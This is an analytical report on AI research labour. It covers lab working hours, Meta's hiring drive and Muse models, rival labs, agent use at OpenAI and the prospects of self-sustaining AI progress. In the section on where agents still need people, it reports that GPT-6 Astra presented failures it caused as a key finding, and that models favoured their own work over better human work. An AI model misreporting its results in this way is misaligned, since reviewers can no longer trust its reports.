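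A short burst of longer hours can make sense before a deadline because the work gets done sooner. On Pencavel's curve, a team that works 60 hours a week for four weeks does what would take 4.9 weeks at 45 hours a week. If everyone then takes a week off, the team has done almost as much after five weeks as it would have at 45 hours a week, but it has finished the work nearly a week earlier. This calculation leaves out any fatigue that builds up during the four weeks. It also depends on people getting the week off, and Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* that no one was taking a holiday.

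The argument is weaker for a permanent schedule, since a lab gains no advantage over a rival that works the same hours. The popularity of 996 among successful companies is poor evidence that it works. Munitions factories had a pressing reason to maximise output, yet many ran weeks so long that the last hours added little or nothing. Pencavel quotes the economist John Hicks, who thought it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could cut hours without losing output.

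The other main defence is that researchers are motivated because they love their work. Sewak says they keep working because they have many good ideas and don't want to leave any unexplored. An interested researcher can probably concentrate for longer than someone turning fuse parts, and may solve a problem while out for a walk. But the munitions workers were also highly motivated, since they earned more when they made more and were supplying an army at war. Their output still levelled off. Motivation may have more effect on people's willingness to work 90 hours than on what they achieve in the last 30.

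If Liang's account is accurate, DeepSeek's success shows that a lab can build strong models without demanding 996. Shorter hours may not have caused that success, because DeepSeek also has very able staff and takes on few projects. A lab that tried to match a larger competitor's whole range of products while working DeepSeek's hours would have a harder time.

Unlike hiring from a rival, longer hours add to the field's total labour. The field loses this benefit if people burn out and leave research. Someone who produces 23 percent more each year for four years does slightly less in total than someone who works at the normal rate for five. A lab that expects the next two years to decide the race may still choose longer hours, even if the field would get more from the longer career.

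## What did Meta's 2025 hiring drive achieve, and how have smaller teams done?

Meta's attempt to catch up with its rivals is the closest we have to a public test of whether a lab can reach the frontier by hiring. In spring 2025 the company was well behind. Within a few months it recruited researchers from most of the leading labs, and since April 2026 it has released enough models for outsiders to track its progress. By October 2026 only one model scored higher than Meta's best on a widely used index. But Meta also spent far more on computing over the same period, so the new staff can't account for all of its progress.

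### Meta before the drive

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics widely panned it. The company later admitted that some of its published test scores came from special versions that ordinary users could not get (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta had also been losing experienced people. By May 2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote the paper introducing the first Llama model still worked there, according to Business Insider.

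Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models, scores 134, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)*. That is only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ten months older. Maverick was still Meta's best model when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so Meta was 16 points behind. When the index launched, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete. On that basis, GPT-5 could handle tasks about nine times as long as Maverick could.

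### The recruits

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Meta therefore got nearly half of a business as well as an executive. But Google and OpenAI, two of Scale's customers, soon cut back their work with it, which probably made the stake less valuable.

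Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub, led its work on products and applied research. Axios reports that the memo announcing the division named eleven other recruits: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from a voice-AI start-up. Several had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, and another had been a technical lead for pretraining Google's Gemini. Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, became chief scientist in July. Wang's background was in data, so Meta depended on these people for their experience in training frontier models.

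Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that Meta had missed its top choices and gone "quite far down their list". He also predicted that the recruiting would cause deep cultural problems at Meta, according to Axios. Altman was trying to persuade his own researchers to stay, so his remarks are weak evidence about the recruits' quality. But some candidates did hesitate because of Meta's poor record in generative AI.

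### A small team with many chips

Mark Zuckerberg argued that the new division's core should be small, telling investors in July 2025 that the best group for frontier research is the smallest one whose members can hold the whole project in their heads. By contrast, he said, hundreds or thousands of people can work productively on separate improvements to Facebook's and Instagram's advertising systems. In an interview with The Information that month, he said recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted as few subordinates and as many GPUs as possible. He saw having the most compute per researcher as an advantage in attracting them.

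The offer is clearly good for the researcher but may not be for the lab. Suppose the elasticity of research effort is 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for staff, as labs' budgets suggest. If a lab halves its staff and keeps the same chips, research effort per person rises by 62 percent, but total effort falls by 19 percent. The lab gains only if the smaller team is more able, or if the people who left were slowing it down.

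In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, leaving just under 3,000 people, according to CNBC. The cuts affected FAIR, Meta's long-established research group, and product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, where many of the new recruits were building the next model. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, and that each person would have more responsibility and influence.

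Meta was still a large AI developer, though. It had cut about a sixth of the division, and in March 2026 it created a separate engineering organisation to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving its models. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that some of the engineers Meta moved there found the data collection mind-numbing. Meta's later models are therefore the work of a small core group supported by a large organisation, so we can't tell from them how well the core group would have done alone.

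### The models since 2025

Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in the same week that the best score rose to 158, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index*. Meta's gap to the best model had therefore narrowed from 16 points to 4 in eight months. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model 52 on a different index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick.

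Part of this jump came from Muse Spark being Meta's first reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had already released a reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had published a method for training one in January 2025. Recruits who had built such models at OpenAI probably saved Meta time and failed experiments, but Meta could have learned the basic method from DeepSeek's paper.

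Meta's pretraining improved too. Its researchers rebuilt the network design, optimisation and data selection over nine months. In a scaling test like Microsoft AI's, the new recipe matched Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). If algorithmic efficiency across the industry triples every year, a tenfold gain normally takes about two years, but Muse Spark came only one year after Maverick. However, a lab that starts from behind can copy methods that others have found. Meta said its recipe also beat the leading base models available for comparison, but these probably didn't include its main rivals' unpublished models.

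Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and long agentic tasks. Later versions closed most of that gap. The table compares Meta's best generally available model with the leading one on Artificial Analysis's index. The index's scoring has changed several times, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| 2026 | Meta's best model | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark, 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 57 | 5 points |
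| July | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 points |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 points |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 points |
| October | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 points |

Gemini's score comes from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking dated 7 June. Using it assumes that the scoring had not changed since April. The October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

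Meta seems to fall further behind between April and July mostly because the scoring changed. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the original Muse Spark only 43 and puts OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had been almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 51. Under the new scoring, Meta was already about 8 points behind in April.

The gap in months also narrowed. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.4 in July, but GPT-5.4 was already out when Meta released the first Muse Spark, so Meta was at least three months behind. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been available since early July, so Meta was roughly two months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) also gives a score of 62 to a stronger setting that only Meta's partners could use at the time.

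On 8 September Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can send emails, shop online and do other tasks with the user's permission. Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full followed in October. Meta has also become competitive in cheap models. Its small model, Muse Ember, matches Claude Haiku 5.5 and costs $0.14 a task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

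Small differences on the index mean little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a correction to the grading in August raised Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points, the largest increase of any model. That is more than the gap between Muse Wonder Full and the leader in October. Meta held second place only briefly, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it in November.

### Andrew Tulloch and other departures

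Two researchers returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining the new division. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's model team and reportedly received a package worth more than $200 million, left for OpenAI after about seven months. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR and was Meta's best-known scientist, left at the end of 2025 to start a company.

Andrew Tulloch's case drew the most attention. He had worked at Meta for 11 years before moving to OpenAI in 2023, where he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati. Meta tried to buy the start-up, but Murati refused, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Meta then reportedly offered Tulloch up to $1.5 billion. The figure assumed the highest possible bonuses and a strong share price, and a Meta spokesperson called it "inaccurate and ridiculous".

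Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later, in October 2025. Thinking Machines said he had left for personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Nobody has disclosed the terms he accepted.

Andrew Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Meta after about eleven months there. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported that he had put off his departure until Meta launched Muse. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was joining Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the story, and no outlet had reported why he left.

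If Tulloch's final package resembled the reported offer and paid out evenly over six years, he gave up about 85 percent of it. So even a very large amount of unvested stock may not keep someone from leaving. But he worked on Muse until the launch, and Meta may consider that worth the cost.

Meta kept recruiting while people left. It hired five founding members of the start-up Thinking Machines in spring 2026, TNW reports. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026) reports that another founder, Luke Metz, joined in August, while Barret Zoph went to Google. Over a year Meta lost slightly more research scientists than it hired, yet its models improved quickly. Either those who left mattered less than those who arrived, or they had already passed on much of what they knew.

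### How much of the recovery came from hiring?

Meta improved much more than the frontier did. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points between August 2025 and April 2026. The same gain would have brought Meta's best model to about 142, but Muse Spark scored 12 points higher. New staff, extra compute and the ease of copying known methods could each explain part of the difference.

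Meta's capital spending, much of it on data centres and servers, rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Its investment in Scale AI equalled only about a fifth of its 2025 capital spending. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) explains that Muse Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than Muse Spark 1.3 because it builds on a larger, stronger base model.

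The tenfold efficiency gain is better evidence that the recruits helped, because a larger cluster does not by itself make a training recipe more efficient. People had to discover the improvements or already know them. But more chips also let them test more changes, so this gain came partly from compute too.

Other firms reached Muse Spark's level while spending far less on staff. In MEO Advisors' June ranking, the Chinese lab MiniMax scored 54.7 and Xiaomi, which is best known for its phones, scored 53.8. Muse Spark had scored 52 two months earlier. MiniMax spent less on its entire staff in the first nine months of 2025 than Meta reportedly offered some individuals for one year. Meta therefore didn't need such expensive recruits to reach Muse Spark's level. The recruits may have helped Meta go further, since by September only Anthropic's models scored higher than Meta's best.

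Nobody knows what Meta's old team would have done with the same chips. It had built good models before Llama 4, and would surely have trained a reasoning model eventually. But the team was already losing people, and Meta might not have trusted it with so much compute. If the new researchers persuaded Zuckerberg to spend more, or the spending attracted the researchers, then hiring and compute aren't separate causes. Meta is also only one firm, and another could copy its hiring and fail because its managers made worse decisions.

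If Altman was right that Meta failed to hire the first choices on its list, a lab can recover without the most sought-after people, as long as it hires enough others who have already trained frontier models.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek got close to the frontier with far fewer people and almost no famous recruits. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from overseas. Most of the staff were new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, or people a few years out of university. In a later Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers, more than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent some time at American institutions.

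The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model used 2,048 GPUs for less than two months. The run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding the experiments, the staff and the purchase of the chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI had shown an early version of o1. Meta, with a much larger staff and many more chips, released Llama 4 three months after R1 and still had no reasoning model.

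DeepSeek has not kept that position. In June 2026 its V4 Pro scored 51.5, while the leading model scored 61.4. An updated version scored 53 in August, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 after that month's correction, which put Meta only 4 points ahead of a lab that had spent far less.

Liang has said that DeepSeek's problem was American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and never money. That is consistent with its small, able team finding good methods quickly but having too little compute to keep up with the leaders. DeepSeek also chose to attempt few things, which may explain some of the gap, since the index covers many kinds of task.

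### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, many of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The company tried to catch up mainly by building data centres quickly. In 2024 it installed 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled that number in another 92. Its Grok 4 model took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025, two years after the company's public launch.

There is no good count of xAI's researchers. Its total staff included many people who labelled training data, about 500 of whom it laid off in September 2025. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it. By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left. Anthropic hired one of them in 2026, according to *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

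The company's models did not fall further behind in the following months. Grok 4.3 was about 8 points behind the leader in June, Grok 4.5 was 6 points behind in July, and Grok 4.6 was 5 points behind in September, tied with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Meta had spent a year recruiting famous researchers while xAI had lost its founders, but both had enormous computing clusters.

This doesn't show that the founders were unimportant. They had built the team and the training software that others went on using, and some of their work may have gone into models released after they left. Their departure could also matter more later, when xAI needs new methods rather than larger versions of existing ones, though by then it may have hired people who can develop them.

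### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines started with a famous team but much less compute than the largest labs. When Murati introduced the company in February 2025, it had about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI. That summer it raised $2 billion before releasing a product. Its first product, released in October 2025, helps customers fine-tune existing open models, so the company did not begin by competing directly with the largest labs.

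Four of the company's co-founders left within a year, and Meta recruited five more founding members in spring 2026. A team of 3,000 can lose nine people without much difficulty, but in a team of 30 they would be nearly a third. The company has also hired people, so the real share was smaller, but those who left knew the most about its plans.

In November 2026 Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the latest version of Artificial Analysis's index. Meta's small model, Muse Ember, scored 36 on the same version, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 33. Inkling 2 Mini does well for the number of parameters it uses, which suggests the company still has researchers with good ideas. But a small model is a poor measure of the best a lab could build. The company plans to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips from early 2027, so a fairer comparison with Meta and xAI may come after that.

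### What the four have in common

All four labs started their recent work with a group of very able researchers, so none of them shows that a firm can reach the frontier by buying chips and hiring ordinary engineers. The central researchers at Meta and xAI had already worked at other frontier labs, while DeepSeek trained most of its own. A lab therefore needs skilled people, but it does not always have to hire them from a rival.

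These four firms' results in 2026 follow computing power more closely than the fame or stability of their staff. Meta and xAI, which have the most compute of the four, were level in September although they had recruited very differently. DeepSeek was several points behind with a steadier team, and Thinking Machines has yet to release a model that competes with the largest ones. Four firms are too few to measure how much each input mattered, especially as they also differ in age, management and aims. But none of them has gained a lasting lead by assembling a famous team.

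## Do AI agents end the shortage of researchers?

AI agents have eased the shortage of people for routine work, but so far they have probably made researchers with good judgment more valuable. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for more total hours than its research staff were working. Agents write code, repair failed jobs and monitor training runs, while people set priorities and correct many of the agents' mistakes.

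### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on what an outside customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million, which is more than OpenAI's average stock award in 2025.

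*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, October) estimates growth with a method that allows the rate to change at certain dates, so the monthly doubling describes a recent spurt, not the whole year. Willison (2026) guesses that access to a new model caused a jump in late July. Such growth can't last long, because twelve monthly doublings would raise the median researcher's use from $600 to about $2.5 million a day.

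Growth in researchers' daily use may already have slowed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November. That is 3.3 times the 90th-percentile figure for mid-August, whereas three monthly doublings would have multiplied it by eight. But the two figures may describe different groups of researchers, and the $23,000 figure may date from before November.

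### What an agent-workday counts

In mid-August OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. It added up the running time of its agents, including those started by other agents, and divided by eight hours. That makes 24.8 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A researcher could reach that by running three agents for the whole workday, or a dozen for about two hours. Before June the ratio was below one, so it more than tripled in about eleven weeks.

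An agent-workday can be worth much less or much more than a researcher's day. If four agents each spend two hours on the same bug and the researcher keeps only one of their fixes, the agents have used a whole agent-workday, most of it wasted. If an agent takes 15 minutes to write a program that would have taken a person all day, the count of agent-workdays rises by only 1/32.

If each agent-workday were as good as a researcher's day, the research organisation would have 4.1 times as much labour. With an elasticity of about 0.3 for labour, as the labs' budgets suggest, its research would go only about 1.5 times as fast unless research compute grew too.

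### Why estimates of the gain differ

Staff surveys are a more direct way to find out how much AI helps, but the answers vary widely. In a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, respondents put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times. The table treats each answer as an increase in research labour, holding compute fixed and using the same elasticity of 0.3.

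| Estimate | Research labour | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, low end | 1.4 times | 1.11 times |
| METR's survey, high end | 2 times | 1.23 times |
| Anthropic's staff | 4 times | 1.52 times |

Researchers asked how much agents speed up their work may give the speedup for one task instead of the whole job. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's week and agents make it ten times as fast. The same work now takes 55 percent as long, so the researcher is 1.8 times as productive, but may answer "ten" when thinking about coding. People also have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, which gets harder once they never work without it. Some of the extra output is also worth less, because people did the most useful things first.

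Counts of code are even harder to interpret. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, but each person's output may have grown by much less than the fivefold increase this might suggest. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, writing only a fifth of the code by hand would cut the time needed for the same work to 60 percent of what it was. If checking Claude's code added back 10 percent of the original time, each person would get about 1.4 times as much done. Line counts also rise when agents write longer programs than people would, or when researchers ask for code they would never have written themselves.

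OpenAI acknowledges that the link between the amount of code and research progress is uncertain. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company's records began in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work, and OpenAI's agents mostly improved on this measure between January and July. But another AI system decides whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear. Exploratory research probably has more unclear outcomes than bug fixes do, so the published rates may overstate how often the agents succeed. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* makes this point about the company's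 report that 98 percent of its employees use its coding agent. That figure doesn't measure how much the agent speeds up research.

### What agents do well

Epoch AI divides frontier AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results, and communicating them. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into these phases, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August, output had grown in every category, and agents were doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. But measuring output by the amount of text makes planning look small, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

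OpenAI's researchers say agents are particularly good at fixing problems with the company's internal systems. Several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main help channels. This is some of the best evidence that agents relieve a real shortage, because those questions used to be answered by the few people who understand very large training systems.

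Agents are less reliable on longer tasks. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

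OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents now finish 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, Udinmwen reports. They score 79 percent on checks of training runs. But they fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers. If agents get one check in five wrong, they can watch a small experiment overnight, but a lab will still want an experienced person on call during its final training run.

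### Where they still need people

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's work, which includes planning research, running pilot experiments, analysing data and designing graphics. In February its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand several of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. In October the organisation gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

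Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that the models did 65 percent of the work. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

People still have to check AI agents' work closely, as one mistake shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. To catch the error, someone had to look at how the experiment worked, not only at its conclusion. If checking takes as long as doing the experiment, the agent saves no time.

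Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for a lab that wants agents to review one another.

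These weaknesses also matter for experiments on new models. Xin found that most of an apparent improvement to the Muon optimiser disappeared once both versions had suitable settings, and an agent that settled for its first result would have missed this. But Epoch AI studies the industry and does not train frontier models, and much of its work is writing and design. Labs can also build tools and train agents for their own research, so their agents may do better at that research than Epoch AI's results suggest.

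In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's and judged that people still had better research taste. Such comparisons are difficult because a lab usually sees only the result of the decision it made. To find out whether the model's choice was better, the lab would have to run both experiments, and sometimes wait to see whether the result held in a larger model.

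The gap may not last. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI. AI could take on other tasks as models improve.

### Why the remaining work becomes more valuable

Suppose a researcher completes one experiment a week, spending four days on coding and one on choosing and interpreting the experiment. If agents take over all the coding, the researcher can complete five a week, as long as the lab has enough chips. Suppose also that better judgment makes one researcher's experiments 20 percent more valuable than a colleague's. Before agents, that judgment added the value of a fifth of an ordinary experiment each week. With agents, the same better judgment adds the value of a whole one, so it is worth five times as much to the lab.

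*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a more general model, in which research consists of many tasks and agents can do a share α of them:

research labour = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the amount of human labour, X is the agents' labour measured in researcher-days, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The paper uses a σ of 0.61, which means the tasks are poor substitutes. Once α exceeds X/(L + X), people and agents together can cover all the tasks evenly, and research labour equals L + X.

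The next table sets L at 1 and X at 3.1. Only for illustration, it treats an agent-workday as being as good as a researcher's day on any task agents can do.

| Share of tasks agents can do | Total research labour | Value of one more researcher, compared with no agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 times |
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.1 times |
| 70% | 4.0 | 1.4 times |
| 76% or more | 4.1 | 1.0 times |

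At first, agents make an extra researcher more valuable, because people can concentrate on the tasks that agents can't do. When agents can do about half the tasks, an extra researcher is worth roughly twice as much as without agents. The value then falls, and once agents can do more than about 76 percent of the tasks, an extra researcher adds no more than another 8 hours of an agent's time. With ten times as many agents, the value would peak at about 9.5 times its level without agents, when agents could do nearly 80 percent of the tasks.

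The model also explains why a lab can't replace an outstanding researcher with a large number of weak ones. In simpler models that measure all research labour on one scale, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. Adding more students doesn't help with a task that none of them can do, and neither does adding more copies of an agent that can't do it.

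The formula leaves out research compute. If a lab's experiments are already waiting for chips, faster coding mostly adds to the backlog, and the value of an extra researcher will rise by less than the table shows. Someone who can choose the best of the waiting experiments would still be very useful.

### Could progress sustain itself?

Better agents speed up the research that produces better agents. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if this loop would keep accelerating it with no more researchers or chips. They write the condition as the sum of two effects:

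a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the flow of new methods when existing methods are 1 percent better. It is below 1 in most industries, because ideas get harder to find. Methods that are 1 percent better also make models c percent more capable, and each 1 percent increase in capability raises the flow of new methods by b percent. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 1, the total effect, a + bc, is 0.9, and growth slows unless the lab adds people or chips.

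Cunningham and colleagues then measure capability with Epoch AI's index. They calculate that the condition holds if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

The labs' recent growth helps explain a threshold of this size. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs triple every year. If better methods add eight points a year to the index, each point takes about 15 percent more input than the last, because 1.15 multiplied by itself eight times is about 3. If the lab stopped adding staff and chips, each one-point improvement in the model would have to make research about 15 percent more productive to make up for the missing growth.

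They roughly estimate that AI has actually raised researchers' productivity by 9 percent per point on Epoch AI's index since the launch of coding agents. The estimate comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it has the weaknesses of any such survey, and errors in those reports could change it substantially. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about a year later, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9 percent per point. If they became only twice as productive, it was 4.4 percent.

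Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that the threshold will be crossed soon. Models have improved since their paper came out in mid-September. By 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead. But higher scores alone do not bring self-sustaining progress closer, because the threshold depends on how much each further point helps research.

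*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives about even odds that progress becomes self-sustaining, which happens in 49 percent of its simulations. This requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks agents can do and their efficiency, meaning the amount of work they do with a given amount of compute. Each has a return that must be above 1. The central estimate of that return is 3.45 for the share of tasks, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

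Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast efficiency is improving. Progress sustains itself in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The estimated odds of self-sustaining progress may be too high, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that labs run short of compute for experiments or training.

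### Will scarcity move or end?

One forecast is that agents will do nearly everything except choose the experiments, so labs will compete even harder for research taste and chips. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

An episode in August suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of uses for chips. The company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after finding signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers shifted about 85 percent of the lost computing power to other models, though they may have used it for less valuable experiments.

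The other forecast is that agents will also learn research taste. A lab could then run thousands of copies of an agent that chooses experiments as well as its best researcher does, which would end the shortage of human researchers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's tests give some reason to take such a date seriously, since the length of software and research tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months.

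But models may improve faster at work with a clear score than at deciding what to work on. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI rapidly gets better at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of improvement models need. Agents might then find many ways to cut the cost of an existing training recipe, but people would still have to think of new approaches. Chips would remain scarce under either forecast, because agents and the experiments they propose both need computing power.

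Agents also affect competition between labs differently than hiring does. Running another agent adds to the field's labour without taking a researcher from a rival. Rivals can often rent similar agents, which limits any one firm's advantage. But the lab that builds the best model can use it before anyone else, and a lab with more chips can run more copies.

### What current hiring shows

Hiring so far fits the first forecast better. Juniors make up a falling share of Anthropic's technical hires, and its managers increasingly prefer people with good judgment, as one would expect if agents were taking over the work labs used to give beginners. But the company may have hired more senior people just because it could now afford them.

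Evidence from other employers is thin. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small personal project, looked at 69 open roles at AI safety organisations. Only 11 gave a minimum number of years of experience, the median minimum was four years, and hardly any roles were open to people with two years or less. Anthropic's job listings had a similarly low share of early-career roles. These figures describe a single moment, so they don't show whether beginners' chances have worsened or whether agents are the reason. According to its *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI now archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings daily, which could reveal a trend.

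Chinese firms still compete hard for the most promising new graduates even as agents improve, so they evidently don't expect agents to replace all beginners soon. They may be hiring graduates who they hope will develop research taste, in which case they could still want fewer ordinary junior programmers.

Agents may change how beginners learn once they are hired. Beginners used to gain experience by fixing failed computing jobs and writing routine code, which agents now do. But a beginner with agents can run more experiments in a year, and so get more practice at choosing them and reading the results. Labs have published too little about how new researchers develop to show which effect is larger.

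AI agents do not yet seem to be ending the shortage of experienced researchers. If they were, labs should be hiring fewer of these researchers and paying them less, but Anthropic's new positions are mostly at middle and senior levels, and Chinese recruiters said in December 2026 that offers to senior researchers were still rising. This is weak evidence about 2028, because a lab that expected agents to replace its researchers in two years would still want the best ones now, since they could help it build those agents before other labs do.
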